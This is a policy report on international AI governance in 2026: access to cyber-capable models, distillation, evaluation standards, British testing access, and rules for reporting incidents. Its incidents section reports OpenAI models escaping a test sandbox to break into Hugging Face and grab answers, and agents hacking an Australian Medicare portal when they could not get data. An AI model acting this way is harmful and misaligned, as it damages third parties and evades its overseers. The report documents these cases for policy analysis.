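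Europe responded by looking for other suppliers and relying on the law. ENISA received Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. By then, the agency already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Commission's powers over the most capable AI models became enforceable on 2 August, but the Commission has not said whether they led to the agreement with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

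A second American supplier protects Europe against a slow or unwilling company, but not against the US government, which can give OpenAI the same kind of order. The Commission's legal powers are also of little help then, since a company cannot obey a European demand for access that American law forbids. Full independence would require a European model of similar strength, but Europe has far less computing power than the United States. The cheaper alternative is to use a Chinese model.

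### China: copying and open weights

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly by copying American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, the White House accused groups, most of them Chinese, of running industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. The Chinese government called the accusation baseless.

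Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller model from a larger one, but the American complaint is that Chinese companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because the American companies hold the records of who used their models, and the Chinese companies know what went into their training data. It is also hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the capability gap, which suggests that without it Chinese models would be about a year behind American ones instead of six months.

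If that estimate is roughly right, restricting access to the strongest models delays Chinese competitors as well as attackers. Washington and American companies both have reasons to want this, so the same restriction can serve safety, national advantage and profit. Distillation can also spread a dangerous skill without its safeguards, because a developer can copy a model's answers without copying the filters that block harmful requests. However, the June export order was not about copying, and Anthropic traced it to the jailbreak report alone.

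China's open-weight models limit what the United States can achieve by withholding its own models. A government or company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides later. It can also run the model on its own computers without letting a foreign supplier see its systems, an issue that was one of the points of disagreement between ENISA and Anthropic. Such a model may be enough for routine security work, as the test with Kimi K2.7 suggests.

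China's open models are a weaker substitute for defending against the newest attacks, since even the later Kimi K3 fell far short of the strongest models in the British and American test on browser flaws. Their openness also helps attackers, who can remove the safeguards. Non-allied states that turn to China for a dependable supply therefore get some protection from American pressure, but they also acquire a stake in models that make everyone's networks less safe.

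This supply may not last. Chinese developers fear that Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models, a source at one leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia. A ban could close the American market and discourage companies elsewhere from using the models, though it could not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing their best models if it came to see them as too dangerous or too valuable to give away. Countries that depend on new Chinese releases would then still have their access decided abroad, though by a different decision-maker.

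### Building frontier AI with allies

Some researchers propose that the United States develop the most advanced AI jointly with its allies, so that membership would determine who gets access. Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, have suggested as a model Intelsat, a satellite communications venture that the United States and ten other countries set up in 1964. The American member at first held 61% of the votes, which allowed it to lead, but it needed some support from other members on important questions. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40%.

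Intelsat fits Ikenberry's account of a leader that limits its own power to keep others in its system. A similar AI partnership would give allies a right to be heard before Washington cut them off, which they lacked in June 2026. It could also reward the Netherlands and Japan for the sales they have given up, since their machines are essential to the supply of chips. Competition between members' companies might ease, leaving more time for safety work.

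The United States had a stronger reason to share satellites than it has to share AI. An international telephone link needs a ground station at the other end, so Washington needed foreign partners from the start, whereas an American AI model works without them. Allies can offer machines, money and researchers, but Washington already gets the machines and can use export controls to keep them from China. In terms of the bargaining models, Washington has a good outside option, so it has little reason to accept a limit of 40% or anything like it.

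Another obstacle is that private companies own the leading models and most of the computers that run them. The American government would have to buy these, take control of them, or persuade their owners to put their best work into a joint project. If the companies also kept building their own models, the partnership would add a competitor to the race rather than end it. More laboratories and staff would also give spies more opportunities to steal the models' weights.

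The effect on China could be the most serious problem. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, a bigger lead is safer only if the laggard responds by giving up or waiting, and a hostile rival can gamble instead. An alliance that openly tried to win the race could increase China's hostility as well as its own lead. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat throughout the Cold War and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite systems could coexist without much danger, but the weakest-link problem remains unsolved if two blocs both train dangerous models.

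Intelsat also shows how restrictions on allies can lead them to build substitutes. In the early 1970s, the United States would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat, even though France and Germany were allies and members of the American-led venture. The condition strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that later took much of the world market for commercial launches. Europe had other reasons to want its own rocket, and needed years and a great deal of money to build one.

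A smaller agreement would deal with much of the problem with fewer concessions. The United States could promise allied governments and operators of critical systems continued access to defensive models, advance notice of any suspension, and a chance to present evidence against it. Washington could still act at once in an emergency, but would have to explain its decision within a few days. The promise would have to be written into law to survive a change of president, and Congress would have to accept limits on an export power that it has been trying to make stricter. To protect people outside the alliance as well, the agreement would need to cover defenders in countries such as India and Malaysia, whose unpatched computers attackers can use against everyone else.

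## AI evaluation standards: who writes and runs the tests

When the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, its officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was and had no agreed test to settle the question. Governments that want to act together on dangerous models need to agree on such tests and run them the same way.

### Why the same model gets different scores

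In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and got different results. On one test, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

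The three teams then compared their code and records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to extract its final answer from the text. A model gets no credit for correct reasoning if it runs out of space before stating its answer or if the grading program fails to recognise the answer. After Singapore corrected its set-up, its score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%.

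The institutes deliberately put different amounts of effort into their prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Some of the test's questions can't be answered from the text, so evaluators can see whether a model makes up an answer.

| Institute | Examples shown | Instructions | Step-by-step reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | No | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | No | 77.5 |
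| United States | None | Detailed, and tuned to the test | Yes | 82.7 |

None of these scores is wrong, but if governments had agreed to treat 80 as the threshold for alarm, only the American institute would have raised the alarm. The higher score is usually more relevant for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will also work on the prompts. The lower one may be closer to what a company's staff will get from a model.

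Newer models' scores can also depend on the software that connects them to the test. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, but 99% when it used different connecting software, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### A network founded in San Francisco

The Llama test was the first joint project of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six members have defence treaties with the United States, while Singapore and Kenya are US security partners without such treaties. China and India did not join, although The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists both among the countries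 that have formed similar institutes.

The United States at first acted much as Kindleberger would expect a leader to. It hosted the meeting, helped run the test and made the results public. The launch also came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. But Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Hersey (2024) was already reporting concerns about the American institute's future in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*.

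### Two tests led by other members

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. They wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The members prepared 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

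The automatic grades looked similar across languages. However, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, especially ones with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also found their own judgements partly subjective, even with a detailed grading guide.

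In a separate part of the exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 cybersecurity prompts, with ten attempts at each. This time the members had agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, a free British software tool, so they had much less to reconcile than in November.

The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out their plans. In the part that Singapore led, two models worked through about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools in nine languages, while testers looked for leaks of sensitive information and help with fraud. The better model's highest pass rate in any language was 57%, and the other's was 35%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the earlier test of ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates had been about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the gap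 is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

One AI grader disagreed with human reviewers in 23% of cases and the other in 28%, and in most languages the graders were too lenient. A government that relied on them alone would have overestimated the agents' safety.

Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which testers changed one setting at a time. Doubling the text a model could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random hurt one model and hardly affected the other, so any fixed value for that setting would have suited one model better. The models ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look weaker than they were.

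Nine participants took part in the July test, every member of the network except the United States. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also omits the United States from its list of participants in the February test. But the United States did contribute to that test, as the network's own report credits it with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity results. The accounts of the July test contain no such credit.

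None of the participants explained the absence in their accounts, but the timing suggests that the change of government in Washington was the reason. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris meeting, and Reuters reported that the American delegation to the summit there would not include the institute's technical staff. In June 2025, the commerce secretary gave the institute, by then called CAISI, a new mandate focused on security and voluntary standards for industry, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The institute was therefore between mandates during the February test, and the July test came only weeks after it received the new one.

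The network's work did not shrink when the United States stepped back, which counts in favour of Keohane's view. The July exercise was the largest so far. France and Kenya wrote new tasks and tools for it, and six countries translated the material and graded the answers in their own languages. Singapore, which is not an American treaty ally, helped lead all three of the network's tests.

The Star reported in May 2026 that the British government had backed its institute with £360 million (about $480 million), while its US counterpart, CAISI, would receive about $10 million that year. The British sum may cover several years, but that would not explain a gap of nearly fifty to one.

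However, this was an easy case for cooperation without a leader, because the participants studied methods and did not have to agree on whether any model was too dangerous to release. They also relied heavily on open-weight models, which they could use without anyone's permission.

### An American draft becomes the common text

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego. That month the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator for 2026.

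Two months later, the members published their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. These include stating the purpose of a test in advance, describing the method so that others can repeat it, and reporting how uncertain the result is. The members also agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, which the Singapore-led exercises had examined. They left open how much to publish about a worrying ability, since the details could help someone reproduce it.

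The American announcement described the same work as serving national goals. NIST wrote that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for American interests. It added that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft guidance NIST AI 800-2.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for a meeting in Seoul, basing it mainly on that draft. The document is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Evaluators first write down why the test is necessary and exactly which ability it should measure. They then look for a test that measures this ability, is neither too easy nor too hard,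 and has answers the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

The evaluator then looks for prompts and settings that bring out the ability, a process called elicitation. The guide recommends splitting the questions into three sets for this. In a 200-question test, an evaluator might try out ideas on five questions, compare prompts on about 145 and keep the last 50 for the final score. Tuning the prompts on those 50 would make the score overstate what the model can do. Finally, the evaluator keeps full records and reads some of the model's answers, looking for software faults, cheating and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

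The guide refers readers to the American draft NIST AI 800-2 about ten times, mostly for more detail. It takes its three principles for designing a test from that draft: results that evaluators can compare, conditions close to real use, and control of costs. But it uses "elicitation" for what the draft calls "performance optimisation", and takes the three-way split from a British protocol. It recommends Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, alongside Britain's Inspect. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the questions left open in February.

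The way the guide was drafted fits a leader that leaves room for others' wishes. Nothing suggests that Washington had to press anyone. It had a detailed draft ready when the others needed one, and they built on it while it was still out for public comment. In the experiment in which groups chose the project their wealthiest member preferred, that member also paid most of the cost. In this case, the United States supplied the main draft, but Britain coordinated the work and spent far more on its institute than the United States did on its own.

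The guide's advice to split questions into three sets also shows little sign of American values and would be just as useful to a laboratory in Beijing. Because the guide is public, it gives Washington little power over its users. The network's membership reflects American interests more clearly, because China has to discuss testing methods with Washington in separate talks.

The guide also omits most of what governments need to judge dangerous capabilities. It does not cover tests of agents in any depth, and it leaves out simulated break-ins like the one Kimi K3 completed. It also omits tests of safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise. Because it does not cover how to interpret results, the members have agreed on how to run the simpler tests but not on which results should cause alarm. They plan to work on agents next.

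### British testers and American permission

A leading state loses little by sharing testing methods, but a developer or its government can withhold unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute receives such models under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the model's announcement. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated break-in, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten a month later. The newer version also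 completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The institute reused the first simulation on Kimi K3 in July, so anyone could compare the Chinese model with the American one.

In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The arrangement broke down in September.

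| Release in 2026 | Access for the British institute |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it |
| Fable 5 (June) | Tested it before release |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September) | Tested it before release |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | White House asked the companies to wait for an American review |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Minister confirmed testing on 12 October |
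| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Tested the underlying model before release |

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI testing institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time the institute had missed a major model before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The government's public reply was milder and cited the test of GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

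Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior American official who said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless American reviewers finished reviewing it first.

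It is less clear who decided about Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes that decision to the White House request too, but Anthropic gave no public reason. The British institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. That suggests the decision was aimed at foreign organisations in general more than at Britain in particular.

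The exclusion was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In November the institute was again among the outside testers of Anthropic's newest model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Narayan was confident that access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

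Britain's experience shows that skill and money go only so far in securing leadership in AI testing. Its institute is larger than its American counterpart and produces results that Americans use, but a request from one White House office put its access to models in doubt. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded that a national AI strategy could not rely on the institute for more than two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that testing should be compulsory. But neither a British law nor the EU's powers would help if the US ordered companies not to share a model.

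Still, excluding Britain also has a downside for Washington. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the British institute has more capacity than CAISI, so an American review without it is likely to miss more. That may have made Britain's lobbying easier, although the White House has not explained why it changed its mind.

Outsiders also cannot check the standard that American reviewers apply. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the administration had refused to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on both the left and the right had asked for its release. Without access to the criteria, other governments cannot adopt them as they can NIST's draft, and an ally that must wait for an American review does not know what it involves.

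### Rules from Brussels, Beijing and Washington

The network's guidance binds nobody. Three other sources of rules put more pressure on companies.

| Source | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Companies that sign; the law behind it covers all providers of the most capable models in the EU | Risk assessment, with sound and repeatable evaluations |
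| Chinese rules for generative AI (since 2023) | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and registration before launch |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six American companies, by their own promise | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |

Companies can use the European code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The code's safety and security chapter requires that evaluations measure what they claim to measure, that their results carry over to real use, and that others can reproduce those results. The network's guide mentions these requirements in a footnote, and following the guide could help a company meet them. European law and the guide's method, which is based largely on an American draft, may therefore be compatible, unlike the rival rules for genetically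 modified crops.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. This pattern roughly fits Drezner's theory, which predicts that companies will accept the rules of a market too valuable to leave. But the code commits signatories to a process and still lets them set many of their own thresholds for which test scores are too high. The European Commission's enforcement powers are also only months old.

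China's binding rules mainly govern the content that models generate for the public. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires at least 90% of a sample of answers to be acceptable. Separate, voluntary Chinese frameworks cover the dangers that concern the network. A government-backed committee added loss of control over AI to its guidance in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed warning levels for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. The binding rules apply to services inside China, so they do little for foreign users who download Chinese open-weight models.

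The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards. These audits check how a company manages risk. They complement tests of the model but can't replace them, because a well-run company may still build a model with a dangerous ability.

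The Accord covers most frontier AI companies, more than any foreign government could persuade to take part. But its force depends on the White House's continued interest and the companies' goodwill, and it places no duty on Chinese developers. The European code covers many of the same companies and is backed by law.

So far, evaluation methods have spread furthest where they are easy to adopt. Institutes in ten jurisdictions have accepted common advice based on an American draft, and evaluators in many of those jurisdictions use British software. Rules about which models are too dangerous have not spread in the same way. The EU's rules have spread abroad through its market, China's have mostly not spread beyond China, and the American framework remains unpublished.

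Two countries that depend on American models are trying to bring the rivals together. In July, Singapore's AI safety institute published a research agenda, the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), with Chinese and Western scientists on its steering committee, including Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They took part as researchers, so the agenda commits no government. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. China and India belong to the G20, so both would have a voice they lack in the network. The United States is also a member, and Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

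## AI incidents: who warns whom

Testing a dangerous model can cause harm. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government data portal in June, but the government did not find out until September.

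### Who noticed and who told whom

The models in the July test had to solve a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its database. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

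The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's own monitoring caught it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack. Four days later, OpenAI got in touch again because an internal investigation had found Hugging Face passwords and keys that needed cancelling. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI's public notice credits its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, but by this timeline the team had not connected it with the attack on Hugging Face.

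Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from the leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The most useful model in this emergency therefore did not come from the country with the strongest models.

The Australian case went more slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote a test file to the server, but apparently did not access any personal records.

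| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 9–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | The victim, within days | OpenAI, around 11 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion and another 30 to report it, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents from the Australian parliament to trace what happened next. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, first saw the email a day and a half later. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), they confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office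 and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Transluce, an independent research lab, searched the public records of a website-scanning service and found that agents had probed three other sites for weaknesses, including one run by an Australian health agency. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that these agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to hacking when they could not get the data. Transluce linked two of the three cases directly to OpenAI.

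Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and a member of the Five Eyes, but its warning about the intrusion came from a company. Press accounts don't suggest that the US government warned Australia, or that it knew of the intrusion in time to do so. The alliance's channels were of little use because only the developer could see the incident.

Anger in Australia changed OpenAI's behaviour. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government set up a taskforce and ordered an urgent review of its response to AI-related cyber incidents. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company would now notify victims before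 it fully understood what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had just alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon also supported compulsory disclosure, which Australia was considering.

### What the reporting rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The code of practice that OpenAI and other companies signed adds deadlines, which start when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report serious disruption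 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An intrusion that only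 copies files would usually fall outside the law.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common format for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them essential, such as what happened, who suffered harm and which AI system was involved. If governments used it, they could compare reports from different countries and spot a fault that had appeared in several. But the format is voluntary, and it does not specify who must send a report or to whom.

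### One intrusion in two countries

Suppose an American company that has signed the EU code is testing a new version of a model it sells in Europe. The new version escapes the test environment and enters the networks of two water companies, one in Germany and one in Malaysia. It copies files but does not disturb the water supply, and neither company notices. The developer finds the intrusion in its own records 30 days later.

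| Day | Event or deadline | Germany | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters both networks | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| 30 | The developer finds the intrusion | No duty to tell the water company | No duty to tell the water company |
| 35 | EU code: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | First report to the AI Office | No comparable report |
| 45 | California: 15 days for a critical safety incident | Probably no report, as nobody was hurt | Probably no report, as nobody was hurt |
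| 63 | EU code: four-weekly update | Second report to the AI Office | No comparable report |

The EU deadline depends on whether the developer considers the breach serious. If it does, the AI Office hears about the breach on day 35 and can warn German officials. But the developer might argue that the breach was minor because the agent only copied files. If the agent had shut down the pumps for weeks, the breach would more clearly be serious, and the deadline would be two days.

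Both countries also have faster rules, but these apply to the victim. Under European cybersecurity law, a company that provides an essential service must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Malaysia gives designated operators of critical systems six hours. In this example, neither deadline starts to run until someone tells the water companies, as happened in Australia, where the target never noticed the intrusion.

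Malaysia could learn of an incident from the developer, an outside researcher, or a government that had received the report, but none of them has to warn Malaysia. Australia's experience shows that an American ally outside the EU would be no better off, so protection depends more on EU law than on an alliance with the United States.

The EU's rules also leave a gap. The duties they impose apply to models that companies put on the European market, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It is less clear how the duties apply to a model that stays inside an American laboratory. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only after the attack.

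This reporting chain also leaves out the US federal government. Companies report to Brussels under the EU code and to a state office under California's law, and that office may share the report with federal agencies but does not have to. Washington might therefore learn late that an American model had broken into a foreign network, which matters more if the network is in China.

### The American and Chinese channel

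The United States and China had already held one official meeting on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the contacts then lapsed.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement was still loose. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

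Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models.

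Trump and Xi approved the idea of an AI communication channel during Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two published texts are almost the same. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese version, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
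|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence (AI) | "Super Intelligence" (SI) |
| Regular dialogue | The two sides agree to establish it | The two countries have established it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "AI incidents" | Agreed, for "SI incidents" |

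The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the usual term. Since the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general, the difference should not affect which incidents count. It may matter more that neither text sets any threshold, whereas Bessent's proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security.

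Trump made clear that the channel would not lead to much sharing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates researchers have published.

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as well as alerts about serious incidents, but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods would help both governments judge whether an incident was serious. China would also get them without joining the network of AI institutes.

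On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to chips. Both leaders still called the talks constructive, and the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two remained far apart on wider rules, as that day's Euronews headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), showed.

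The main news about AI came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break only the broader rule.

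The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, wording that could cover civilian as well as military systems. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. So far, the main evidence for it is one American official's statement, whereas in 2024 both governments put the pledge on nuclear weapons in writing.

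### What a thin channel can do

The published texts do not define an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that it could be a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a market crash. The texts also do not name the officials on each side, set a deadline for a call or state a role for companies.

Even so, a simple line of communication between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, imagined an incident like the OpenAI intrusions in which agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would now assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries need only recognise that they share weaknesses to set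 up such a channel, and do not have to trust each other first.

How much a call would achieve depends on whether companies tell their government about accidents. Suppose that Beijing finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington always calls after an accident, and falsely claims an accident after half of its deliberate attacks, a call raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 67%. But if companies tell Washington about only half of their accidents, Washington can call after only half of them. A call is then as likely after an attack as after an accident, so Beijing's estimate stays at 50%.

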